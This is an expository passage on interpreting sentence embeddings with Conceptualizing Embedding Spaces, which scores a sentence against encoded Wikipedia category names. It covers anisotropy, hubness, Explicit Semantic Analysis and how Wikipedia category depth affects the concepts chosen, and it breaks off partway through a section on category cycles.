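# Explaining sentence embeddings with concepts from a knowledge graph

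## Sentence encoders, category graphs and the idea of a concept-level explanation

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. Programs for search, clustering and text classification use embeddings because numbers are easy to compare, but a person can't tell from the numbers what the sentence means. A concept-level explanation translates the embedding into named concepts. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", from a CNN article, the first three concepts are the Wikipedia categories Viruses, Disease outbreaks and Virus taxonomy.

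Simhi and Markovitch (2022) produced this result in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, using a method they named Conceptualizing Embedding Spaces (CES). Their encoder, all-distilroberta-v1, represents every text as 768 numbers. They used the article's first ten sentences to pick the candidate categories, but CES ranks the categories from these numbers alone, so the ranking describes the embedding. If the encoder had placed the sentence among texts about computer security, a correct translation would have put computing categories on top, even though the sentence is obviously about disease to a reader.

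### How an encoder places similar texts close together

An encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, then computes a vector for each token that also depends on the surrounding tokens. A pooling step merges the token vectors into one, the sentence embedding. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes the plain average as the most common way to do this. For token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the embedding is then $s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t x_t$. The embeddings of a five-word sentence and a fifty-word one have the same number of dimensions, so a program can compare them directly.

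The usual measure for that comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling either vector doesn't change the similarity, because it depends only on direction.

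Much of this design's appeal is its speed. BERT, an influential 2018 language model, had to process two sentences together to rate how alike they were. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculated in *Sentence-BERT* that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes almost 50 million runs, or about 65 hours. With one embedding per sentence, the same search takes about five seconds.

The vectors have to be good, and a language model does not produce good ones without further training. Reimers and Gurevych tested how well cosine similarity ranked sentence pairs against reference ratings of relatedness on seven benchmark datasets. Averaging BERT's output vectors gave a mean rank correlation of 54.81 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), worse than the 61.32 from averaging GloVe vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. Training BERT further on about a million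 sentence pairs labeled "contradiction", "entailment" or "neutral" raised the correlation to 74.89.

Today's standard recipe for the extra training is contrastive learning, which pulls paired texts together and pushes others apart. Each training example has a text $x$, a partner $y^+$ that belongs with it, and some texts $y_i^-$ that do not. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, gives the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

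$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is a similarity score, typically the cosine, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and there is one wrong text. If the partner scores 0.8 and the wrong text 0.2, the loss is about 0.0025. If both score 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and training adjusts the network to score the partner higher than the wrong text.

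The recipe has stayed in use through several generations of language models. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) applies the same loss to large language models, and *Neurograf v1* (2026) uses a pool of roughly 1.2 million related pairs to turn two Romanian text-generating models into encoders.

The training pairs, rather than the loss, define similarity, and different collections of pairs define it differently. In one experiment, Reimers and Gurevych used triplets of sentences from Wikipedia articles, counting two sentences as similar if they came from the same section. In a triplet about the broadcaster Alice Arnold, a sentence about her joining a BBC drama company in 1988 counts as similar to one about media attention in 2012 and dissimilar to one about golf. In another dataset, of arguments from online debates, two texts had to make similar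 claims for similar reasons to count as similar. The encoder in the virus example, *all-distilroberta-v1*, learned from 21 datasets, according to its Hugging Face page. When such an encoder puts two texts close together, it can be hard to tell which kind of similarity was responsible.

### Why single dimensions usually have no readable meaning

Trying to interpret each of an embedding's 768 numbers separately will probably fail, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the two vectors from the earlier example by 90 degrees turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3) and (4, 3) into (−3, 4). Every coordinate changes, but the cosine similarity is still 0.96. Rotation preserves cosine similarity in any number of dimensions. A loss built only on cosine similarities is therefore the same for an embedding space and every rotated copy of it, so minimizing that loss does not by itself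 align concepts with axes.

*Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of vectors for single words, notes that the orientation of the space is random from one training run to the next. Sentence encoders usually start from an existing language model, so their orientation is less arbitrary, and an individual axis may happen to carry a meaning, but there is no general reason to count on it. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that words of praise may well have similar vectors, but that one particular dimension is unlikely to stand for praise.

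Pooling makes sentence embeddings even harder to interpret. According to Tehenan and colleagues, averaging the token vectors mixes grammatical features, shades of context and superficial cues into one dense vector, which makes them hard to separate.

Experiments on shrinking embeddings also suggest that information is spread across the dimensions. Takeshita and colleagues, whose result *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites, removed up to half of the dimensions at random and saw only minor losses in retrieval and classification. If each dimension held its own concept, removing half of them should have removed half the concepts. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which two encoders classified texts almost as well with only 8 dimensions, 0.2% of the original number. If eight dimensions can sort texts into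 many topics, each is unlikely to represent a single topic. However, cutting the embeddings of another encoder, E5-large, to 128 dimensions lowered performance by about 13 points.

### A category graph as the vocabulary

Since the axes have no names, CES takes its names from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are concepts and whose links are relations between them. It needs a specific kind called a category graph, in which every link runs from a broader concept to a narrower one. Wikipedia has a very large one because its editors file articles under categories, and those categories under broader ones. A category can have several parents, so the branches overlap and the graph is not a tree.

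In Simhi and Markovitch's version of the graph, Health lies directly below the root, the single node at the top. Public health is a child of Health. Disease outbreaks, one of the concepts in the opening example, lies further down.

The depth of a category is the length of the shortest path to it from the root. Health has depth 1, Public health depth 2 and Disease outbreaks depth 3. The definition specifies the shortest path because a category with several parents can have several paths leading to it, some much longer than others. The shortest path to Disease outbreaks passes through a category at depth 2, which need not be Public health.

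In an is-a link, everything in the narrower category also belongs to the broader one. Formally, if $\mathrm{Obj}(c)$ is the set of objects that belong to concept $c$, then $c_1$ is-a $c_2$ when $\mathrm{Obj}(c_1) \subseteq \mathrm{Obj}(c_2)$. A link from Disease outbreaks to a category of hepatitis outbreaks would qualify, since every hepatitis outbreak is a disease outbreak. A link from Viruses to Virus taxonomy would not, because Virus taxonomy includes the rules for classifying viruses, which are not themselves viruses. Wikipedia doesn't label its is-a links, so anyone who wants a hierarchy of kinds has to estimate which links qualify.

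### What a concept-level explanation states

A concept-level explanation states what a text is about, according to the encoder, in terms a person already knows, which here are category names. CES runs each category's name through the same encoder as the text and scores the text by how close the two embeddings are. Viruses comes first in the example because its embedding is closer to the sentence's embedding than that of any other candidate name.

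This avoids the problem with axes, because rotating the whole space rotates the embeddings of the names and the sentence together and leaves every score unchanged. No individual dimension has to mean anything, and Simhi and Markovitch say explicitly that they do not assume one does. They also need no access to the encoder's inner workings, only the vector it produces for a given text.

The explanation can include only concepts that are in the graph. Wikipedia's categories are mostly subjects, so an explanation built from them mostly describes a text's topic. Simhi and Markovitch left sentiment analysis out of their classification tests because their concept set lacked the concepts needed for the task. An embedding may well encode that a film review is hostile, while its top categories show only that the text is about films.

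### Other ways to explain an embedding

Most research on explaining text embeddings has instead tried to explain the similarity score between two texts. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025), a primer on that work, sorts the methods into space-shaping, set-based and attribution-based approaches. Space-shaping methods build an embedding space whose parts have a known meaning. Set-based methods keep a separate vector for each token, or for each statement drawn from the text, and show which vectors match across the two texts. Attribution-based methods leave the encoder unchanged and trace the similarity score back to the input words.

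Attribution is easy to confuse with CES because both can explain an existing encoder without retraining it. An attribution method typically compares two texts and returns a grid showing how much each pair of tokens, one from each text, contributes to the similarity score. In the exact version of one such method, the contributions add up to the score, but that version requires some retraining. The grid can show that "virus" in one sentence and "infection" in another account for much of the sentences' similarity. It does not describe either sentence's embedding on its own, a limitation that Tehenan and colleagues also point out, whereas a concept-level explanation needs only one text.

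A probe is a small model that researchers train on frozen embeddings to predict a label chosen in advance. If it succeeds, the embeddings contain information about that label. Tehenan and colleagues trained probes to predict parts of speech from the token vectors inside three sentence encoders. A linear probe was up to 89% accurate on one encoder, while control probes stayed near chance. Because a probe needs labelled examples of a chosen property, it can confirm that an embedding distinguishes nouns from verbs, but it will not show that a sentence lies near Disease outbreaks unless researchers train it to predict that concept.

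The rotation argument counts against assigning a meaning to each dimension, at least for ordinary encoders, but the approach works if the dimensions are built to have meanings. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) does this with yes/no questions. A sentence reporting a study on the benefits of exercise gets a 1 for "Is it about health?" and a 0 for "Is it about politics?". This produces a new, readable embedding but does not make the original 768 numbers any easier to interpret. Another option, used in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is to learn a new set of features from the embeddings and name them afterwards.

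### Three questions about a concept profile

Opitz and colleagues warn that none of the methods they review is guaranteed to be faithful, and they advise treating each as one piece of evidence about a model. The same caution applies to CES and its concept profiles, the lists of concept scores it produces. Whether a profile is faithful, whether it is readable and whether it shows understanding are separate questions.

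A category profile is faithful if it groups and separates texts as the encoder's vectors do. If two sentences are far apart in the original space but receive nearly identical categories, the profile has lost information that distinguishes them.

A thought experiment by Simhi and Markovitch shows why familiar labels are not enough to make an embedding readable. Suppose each of its 768 dimensions is labelled with a random English word. The numbers don't change, so any classifier that uses them will give the same answers as before, but a person can't learn anything from the labels about what the encoder has done with a text. For an embedding to be readable, someone who sees only the top few concepts should be able to work out how the encoder places the text.

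Whether an encoder understands a sentence is harder to establish. A profile might describe an embedding perfectly, in words anyone can follow, without showing whether the encoder represents the meaning of "contagious" or has merely learned which words tend to appear in similar texts. The field's vocabulary can obscure this distinction. Reimers and Gurevych call their embeddings "semantically meaningful", but explain in a footnote that they mean only that semantically similar sentences are close together in the vector space.

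## Scoring a sentence against named concepts

The user supplies CES with an encoder, a set of concepts and a way to write each concept as text. Simhi and Markovitch define the method for any choice of these, and it involves no training.

### The mapping, step by step

Let $f$ be the encoder, $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_n\}$ the concept set and $\tau$ a function that returns a text for each concept. (This $\tau$ is unrelated to the constant $\tau$ in the contrastive loss.) For a Wikipedia category, $\tau$ can return the category's name.

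CES first encodes the text of every concept. The resulting vectors are the anchors:

$$\hat{c}_i = f(\tau(c_i))$$

Anchors depend only on the encoder and the concepts, so CES computes them once and reuses them for every sentence. It then takes the embedding $l$ of the sentence and measures its similarity to each anchor:

$$\mathrm{CES}(l) = \big(\mathrm{sim}(l, \hat{c}_1), \dots, \mathrm{sim}(l, \hat{c}_n)\big)$$

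This list is the concept profile. The definition allows any similarity measure, but cosine similarity is the natural choice for encoders trained with it.

If the encoder returns vectors of length 1, the cosine is the dot product, and the calculation becomes one matrix multiplication, $\mathrm{CES}(l) = M \cdot l$. Row $i$ of $M$ is $\hat{c}_i$, the anchor for concept $i$. Column $j$ holds the concept scores of the unit vector along dimension $j$, so it shows how much that dimension adds to or subtracts from each concept's score.

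A small example with three dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose a sentence has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the anchors are (0.8, 0.6, 0) for Viruses, (0, 0.6, 0.8) for Marketing and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for Life. All four vectors have length 1. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.6 & 0\\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.8\\ 0.6 & 0 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.96\\0.48\\0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

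Viruses scores 0.96, Marketing 0.48 and Life 0.36, so a reader who sees only the top concept sees Viruses.

### The text that stands for a concept

An anchor represents a category's name, not the articles filed under it. The names in Simhi and Markovitch's graph average 4.25 words, which is short for an encoder trained largely on sentences, and a name can be misleading. When they scored "This is now a very contagious virus" against the categories at depth 3, Viral marketing, a category about advertising, came fifth, just behind Vaccination. Its high score correctly shows that all-distilroberta-v1 places the name near the sentence, but not whether the encoder has misplaced the sentence or the name.

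Simhi and Markovitch also tried a richer version of $\tau$, which adds two of the category's children in the form "X such as Y and Z". They expected this to help by bringing in knowledge from the graph and giving the encoder something closer to a full sentence. To test it, they trained one classifier on the original embeddings and another on the concept scores, and counted how often the two chose the same label. Across seven topic datasets, the richer text changed this agreement by at most 0.01, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

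Plain names are therefore good enough for classification. But the classifiers used hundreds of concept scores at once, so a few bad anchors would hardly have affected them. A person who reads only the top three or five concepts is more likely to be misled by a name like Viral marketing, and the experiment did not test whether the richer text changes those top concepts.

### What a concept score is not

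The scores, including the 0.96 for Viruses, are cosines rather than probabilities. They can be negative, and the three in the example add up to 1.80.

Nor is a score a share of the text. To split the example sentence into parts, one would have to write its vector as a sum of anchors, and in this case there is exactly one way to do so:

$$(0.6, 0.8, 0) = 1 \cdot \text{Viruses} + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \text{Marketing} - \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \text{Life}$$

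Life has a score of 0.36 but a weight of −1/3. Its score is positive because its anchor has a cosine of 0.48 with the Viruses anchor and 0.64 with the Marketing anchor, so it picks up some of the similarity that belongs to them. CES compares the text with each concept separately and makes no allowance for what the concepts have in common. (Sparse decomposition methods look for weights instead, and try to keep most of them at zero.)

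The same content is therefore counted repeatedly when concepts overlap. For the virus sentence, the three categories in the opening example are followed by COVID-19 pandemic in Europe and COVID-19 pandemic in Asia, although the sentence mentions neither continent. These five entries mostly repeat one observation, and they can push a second theme off the short list that a reader sees.

### Crowded embeddings raise every score

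A similarity score of 0.75 can be high for one encoder and ordinary for another. Simhi and Markovitch report that the encoder sentence-t5-large gives "FC Barcelona" and "politics in Spain" a similarity of 0.75, while all-distilroberta-v1 gives the same pair 0.30. Much of this difference probably comes from anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to cluster in a narrow cone.

A simple way to measure the crowding is to average the embeddings of many unrelated texts. If the embeddings pointed equally in all directions, they would cancel out and average close to zero. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 encoders in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, and for most of them the average was a long vector $\mu$. For embeddings of length 1, the squared length of $\mu$ equals the average cosine between two randomly chosen texts, since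 the average of $e \cdot e'$ over independent pairs of embeddings $e$ and $e'$ is $\mu \cdot \mu$.

| Encoder | Length of $\mu$ | Average cosine of two random texts |
|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| sentence-t5-large | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

By this measure, the 0.75 from sentence-t5-large is not far above what two random Wikipedia sentences would get.

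Training can produce this crowding. According to the *e5 large* page on Hugging Face, the model's cosines lie between about 0.7 and 1.0 because the developers set the temperature, a constant in the contrastive loss, to 0.01. Suppose the right partner scores 0.85 and a wrong text 0.80. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is about 0.47, so training keeps pulling the two scores apart. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is already below 0.01, so training does little to separate them further. In the Hugging Face thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user reported a cosine of 0.847 between "beautiful" and "wound" with a model trained at this temperature. The developers replied that only the relative order of the scores matters.

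Their reply is well supported for encoders like theirs. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on 19 encoders. On ten of them, including E5-large, the best alternative beat cosine at ordering sentence pairs by only 0.001 in rank correlation. A shared component that raises all scores by a similar amount makes them look too high but largely preserves their order.

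The order is less reliable when an encoder concentrates most of its variation in a few directions. In GPT-2, an older text-generating model, a single coordinate accounts for 41% of the variance, and two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996. On the nine encoders with this problem, mostly language models without similarity training, cosine reached an average rank correlation of 0.324. Removing the ten dominant directions raised it to 0.417. As a control, Parupudi removed ten random directions, which barely reduced the other measures' lead over cosine. A profile of a well-trained sentence encoder is therefore more reliable than a profile of raw GPT-2 vectors, to which Simhi and Markovitch also applied CES.

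Crowding matters most when someone compares scores across encoders or sets a fixed threshold, such as "report every concept above 0.5". It can also affect tests for social bias. The Word Embedding Association Test compares a word's cosines with different groups of named words, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) explains that crowding can shrink or inflate the differences the test measures.

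The shared component is easy to remove. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) reports a median cosine of 0.833 between two arbitrary papers in a collection of transportation research. Removing the mean and the dominant direction, and putting every dimension on the same scale, lowered the median to −0.010.

### Hubs: vectors that lie near everything

Ranking the concepts by score removes the effect of an increase that all the scores share, but not the effect of a larger increase in one concept's score. In high-dimensional data, some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbors of very many other points, while most points are neighbors of few or none. A category whose anchor is a hub would rank near the top of many profiles, whatever the texts were about.

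Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, trace hubs to the mean vector. For vectors of length 1, the average score of concept $i$ over all texts is $\mu \cdot \hat{c}_i$. An anchor that points in nearly the same direction as $\mu$ therefore starts with an advantage on every text. Centering, which means subtracting $\mu$ from the text's embedding $x$ before scoring, removes exactly that advantage:

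$$(x - \mu) \cdot \hat{c}_i = x \cdot \hat{c}_i - \mu \cdot \hat{c}_i$$

The corrected score is the original score minus the concept's own average. (Subtracting a vector from the anchors as well would shift all the scores of a given text equally and leave their order alone.)

In the three-dimensional example, suppose the average text embedding is $\mu$ = (0.5, 0, 0.6) and a sentence about the evolution of viruses has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6).

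| Concept | Average score | Contagious virus: raw | Contagious virus: centered | Virus evolution: raw | Virus evolution: centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Marketing | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Life | 0.78 | 0.36 | −0.42 | 0.96 | 0.18 |

Life is the hub in this example, scoring 0.78 on the average text. It ranks first for the sentence on virus evolution with a score of 0.96, but after centering, Viruses ranks first. Marketing's score of 0.48 is the same as its score on the average text, so it gives no information about either sentence.

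Hubs do occur in all-distilroberta-v1, the encoder that Simhi and Markovitch mainly used. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) counted how often each text appears among the ten nearest neighbors of the others. They measured how lopsided these counts are by their skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. For this encoder, the skewness was 6.61 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, but only about 2 on two other datasets. In one case Nielsen and Hansen inspected, the hubs included ten posts that were empty or contained only spaces, each among the nearest neighbors of more than 100 other posts.

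Search engines built on embeddings have the same problem. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages and found that, with one pooling method, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any top ten. At least 30% had to be missing, because 6,980 top-ten lists can hold at most 69,800 different passages. The rest were missing because hubs appeared in many of the lists.

These measurements concern texts that are neighbors of other texts. Category names are much shorter and might form more hubs or fewer. Computing each concept's average score over a collection of texts would show which. A high average is not always a fault, because a broad category such as People probably should be fairly close to many texts. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) observes that researchers have proposed many ways to reduce hubs but have rarely asked whether hubs are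 always harmful.

Centering helps somewhat in practice. Suzuki and colleagues found that it raised the share of nearest neighbors from the right cluster from 22.7% to 31.6% in an artificial dataset with ten clusters, and from 38.4% to 41.0% on a set of news transcripts. Their argument covers dot products after centering. Many programs instead rescale the centered vectors to length 1 and use cosine, which gives a similar but not identical correction. Nielsen and Hansen reduced hubs more with a two-part method that reshapes every dimension into a bell curve and then counts two texts as close only if each is near the other. For all-distilroberta-v1 on 20 Newsgroups, it cut the skewness from 6.61 to 2.05 and the error rate of a nearest-neighbor classifier from 32.2% to 29.6%. On the two datasets with few hubs, the error rate hardly changed.

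The correction can also make results worse. When Ren and colleagues removed the mean direction, classification improved for most of their 38 encoders and clearly worsened for none, but search results got worse for several, including sentence-t5-large. Full whitening, which also forces every direction to have the same variance, hurt performance for all five encoders they tried it on, by up to 5.18 percentage points. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* likewise suggests that the best degree of spread depends on the task. Subtracting only the mean seems the safest choice for concept profiles. The profile then describes how a text differs from the average text, which is usually what a reader wants to know, but it no longer describes the original vector.

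### Explicit Semantic Analysis

Shaul Markovitch had described texts by their scores on Wikipedia concepts fifteen years before CES, when neural sentence encoders did not yet exist. His 2007 paper with Gabrilovich, *Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis*, introduced Explicit Semantic Analysis (ESA), which treats each Wikipedia article as a concept. A longer account, *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014), gives the example of the word "cat", which relates strongly to the concepts "feline" and "pet" and somewhat less strongly to "mouse" and "Tom & Jerry".

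ESA gets these strengths by counting words. The weight of a word $w$ on a page $p$, in the version that *Thematically Reinforced Explicit Semantic Analysis* (2014) sets out, is

$$t_p(w) = \big(1 + \log f_p(w)\big) \cdot \log\frac{N}{N_w}$$

where $f_p(w)$ is the number of times the word occurs on the page, $N$ the number of pages and $N_w$ the number of pages that contain the word. Take a word that occurs ten times on a page. If only 1,000 pages out of a million contain it, its weight is about 22.8 (with natural logarithms). If half of all pages contain it, the weight is about 2.3. A text's score on an article is the sum of the weights of its words.

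ESA rates how related two texts are by taking the cosine of their score vectors. Its ratings correlated with human judgments at 0.75 for pairs of words and 0.72 for pairs of texts, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 for the best earlier methods. Gabrilovich and Markovitch also stressed that natural concepts make the model easy to explain to its users.

ESA has trouble when two texts share a subject but no articles. Shalaby and Zadrozny (2017), in *Learning Concept Embeddings for Dataless Classification via Efficient Bag of Concepts Densification*, give an example from 20 Newsgroups. The top articles for the category "Hockey" included Detroit Red Wings, and those for one hockey post were Paul Kariya, Boston Bruins and Bobby Orr. The similarity between the category and the post was 0.0, because ESA keeps only a few hundred articles per text and treats different articles as unrelated. When Shalaby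 and Zadrozny gave each concept a learned vector, so that related articles could count as partial matches, the similarity rose to 0.80 or more.

CES avoids such zeros because every text has some similarity to every anchor. More importantly, CES scores describe the encoder under study, because that encoder produces both the text's vector and the anchors. An ESA score depends on which words Wikipedia's editors used in an article, so it is the same for every encoder.

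### Relative representations

The anchors may not have to be concepts. *Wikipedia Arborification and Stratified Explicit Semantic Analysis* (2012) mentions critics who denied that ESA's success depended on its pages corresponding to concepts. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) replace a vector with the list of its cosines with the anchors, as CES does, but their anchors are items from the data, often picked at random.

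They are meant to make different models compatible. Two networks trained separately on the same task can end up with spaces that are roughly rotated copies of each other. Their raw vectors then differ, but their similarities to the same anchors nearly match because rotation doesn't change cosines. Moschella and colleagues tested this on about 20,000 English words with vectors from two older word-embedding models, FastText and Word2Vec. A word's raw vectors in the two models had an average cosine of 0.01. Replacing each vector with its similarities to 300 random words raised the average to 0.86. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, lists joining parts of models trained on different languages as one use of the method.

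For that purpose, nobody has to read the 300 numbers. A similarity of 0.7 to a randomly chosen word would mean little to a person, but CES profiles are readable because their anchors have informative names. Whether random anchors would preserve an encoder's information just as well is a separate question that can be tested.

Relative representations are also sensitive to crowding. Shifting the whole space changes the cosines, although rotating it does not. Moschella and colleagues assume that networks keep their spaces roughly centered, but the long mean vectors that Ren and colleagues measured show that many text encoders do not.

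## Graph depth and the choice of concepts

CES needs a set of concepts before it can score anything, and that set determines how detailed a profile can be. The simplest choice is to take every category at one depth. Simhi and Markovitch's version of Wikipedia's graph has 37 categories at depth 1, 706 at depth 2 and 3,467 at depth 3. Users can choose depth 1 to find a text's general subject or depth 3 for more detail.

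Changing the set of concepts changes which ones can rank at the top, but not any concept's score. A reader who sees only the top five can therefore get very different impressions of the same embedding depending on the graph depth.

### The virus sentence at different depths

At depth 1, the top concept for "This is now a very contagious virus" is Mass media. Health, another of the 37 categories, scores lower. Someone who read only the top concept would conclude that the encoder represents the sentence as being about the media.

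There are several possible explanations. The anchor for Mass media may be a hub. Measuring its average score on unrelated texts would test this. The word "viral", which people use for both infections and videos, may have linked the two subjects in the encoder's training data. Or the single word "Health", which also covers diet and exercise, may be a poor match for a sentence about infection.

Broad categories have attracted the wrong items in other work too. In *Joint Embeddings of Hierarchical Categories and Entities*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2016) trained vectors for Wikipedia's articles and categories together, then assigned 450 articles to the nearest of 15 categories. About 91% of the assignments were right, but several articles from other categories were assigned to "weather".

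At depth 3 the concepts are more specific, but the larger set also makes accidental matches like Viral marketing more likely. Suppose each unrelated category has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring high on a text by accident, perhaps because of a shared word. A set of 37 categories would then produce an average of 0.04 accidental matches per text, while a set of 3,467 would produce about 3.5, enough to fill most of a list of five if nothing relevant scored higher. Relevant categories usually do score higher, because the larger set also contains better matches.

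So neither depth is safer in general. A small set can lack a good concept for the text, so that a poor match ranks first, while a large set has more names that can mislead. Comparing the profiles at two depths helps somewhat. If Mass media ranked first at depth 1 but no media category scored well at depth 3, a reader would have good reason to distrust the depth 1 result.

### Whether depth measures generality

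Categories at the same depth often aren't about equally general, although using depth to set the level of detail assumes that they are. In Simhi and Markovitch's graph, Public health, a whole field of medicine and policy, is at depth 2, and so is Organizations associated with the COVID-19 pandemic, which covers organizations connected with a single event.

The cause is the use of the shortest path. If $P(c)$ is the set of parents of category $c$, and the root has depth 0, then

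$$d(c) = 1 + \min_{p \in P(c)} d(p)$$

A category's depth depends only on its parent nearest the root. If all nine of a category's parents are at depth 8, its depth is 9, but an editor who wants to make the topic easy to find can reduce that to 2 by adding a single link to a parent at depth 1. The category's depth is then smaller than that of nine of its own parents, which is strange for a measure of specificity.

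Depth can also overstate how specific a category is. Wikipedia's categorization guideline recommends extra categories that organize other categories, and gives The Beatles albums as an example. Editors put that category under Albums by artist, which is under Albums by person, which is under Albums. Nearly every album has an artist, so the two categories in between hardly narrow the subject, but they add two to the depth along this route.

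The CES sets are shallow compared with the depth of another version of the graph. Li and colleagues used a graph from December 2015 with 793,856 categories and a maximum depth of 18. They called categories within 5 links of the root large, those 6 to 10 links away medium, and those 11 to 18 links away small. They gave philosophy as an example of a large category and dogs as an example of a small one. By this division, all three of Simhi and Markovitch's fixed-depth sets consist of large categories. A set that stopped at depth 3 in Li and colleagues' graph would have no category for dogs, even though "dog" is an everyday word.

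The choice of root also matters, because depth is measured from it. *Contents*, the category at the top of Wikipedia, makes a poor root. *Evolution of Wikipedia's Category Structure* (2012) points out that its immediate subcategories include Wikipedia administration and Wikipedians, which have nothing to do with the subjects of articles. Li and colleagues started from a category called "main topic classifications" instead. Editors can change what this category contains, which changes the depths below it. One copy of Wikipedia's *Category:Main topic classifications* lists 33 subcategories, while Simhi and Markovitch had 37 at depth 1. If editors move a main topic down one level, everything that reached the root only through that topic moves down too.

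Small inconsistencies also appear within a single paper. For example, Simhi and Markovitch's tables list Astronomical catalogues at two different depths. Such an error doesn't affect the category's score, but it does affect whether the category belongs in a fixed-depth set.

### What a link in Wikipedia's graph means

Under the guideline, editors should arrange categories in something close to a true hierarchy of kinds. Members of a subcategory should also belong to the parent category, "with possibly a few exceptions", and no chain of categories may lead back to its starting category.

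The guideline's own example shows how loosely editors apply the first rule. Cities in France is a subcategory of Populated places in France, which is a subcategory of Geography of France. The first link is an is-a link, since every city is a populated place, but the second only connects places to a topic that covers them, since Paris is not a geography.

This happens because there are two kinds of category. A set category has a plural name and contains examples of a kind. Operas, for instance, contains articles about particular operas. A topic category has a singular name and contains anything relevant to a subject, so Opera can also include singers and opera houses. If a chain of links passes through a topic category, the things at the bottom may not be instances of the category at the top. *Structuring Wikipedia Articles with Section Recommendations* (2018) concludes that the network is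 too noisy to give a clean concept hierarchy because it mixes subcategory links with many sorts of unlabelled relations.

Researchers who need a hierarchy of kinds therefore clean the graph first. The survey *Machine Knowledge* (2020) divides the work into three steps: removing categories that do not name a type of thing, removing links that are not is-a links, and building a graph without cycles from what remains. A simple rule for the second step is to compare the main nouns of the two linked categories' names. "American baritones" and "baritones by nationality" share the main noun "baritones", so the link between them is probably an is-a link. "Virus taxonomy" and "Viruses" have different main nouns, so the rule would reject that link.

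The filtering rules determine how much of the graph remains. *Entity Extraction from Wikipedia List Pages* (2020) keeps a category only if its main noun is plural, then removes doubtful links and cycles. This cut the number of categories by about a third, from 1,091,405 to 738,011, and the number of links by about half, from 2,635,718 to 1,324,894.

Such strict cleaning would probably make CES worse. The plural rule keeps Viruses and Disease outbreaks, but it removes Health, Public health and Vaccination, whose main nouns are singular. These name topics rather than types of object, and CES needs topics more because they describe well what a text is about. The associative links matter mainly when someone reads the graph as a scale from general to specific, or expects a text's score on a category to agree with its score on the parent category.

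A hand-made hierarchy avoids much of the noise but has other limits. *On Type-Aware Entity Retrieval* (2017) compares the more than 1.16 million categories in Wikipedia with the ontology of DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The DBpedia ontology has 712 classes on 7 levels, almost exactly as many classes as the CES set has concepts at depth 2. Its makers defined the classes from the most common infoboxes, the fact tables at the side of articles. Because the classes are types of things that have infoboxes, the ontology would probably be better at showing that a text is about a musician than that it is about vaccination.

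### Why removing cycles does not correct the depths

Cycles are the best-known defect of the category graph. In the French Wikipedia, the categories Zoologie and Animal each contained the other. Zoology is the study of animals, so either link makes some sense, but they can't both lead from a broader category to a narrower one.

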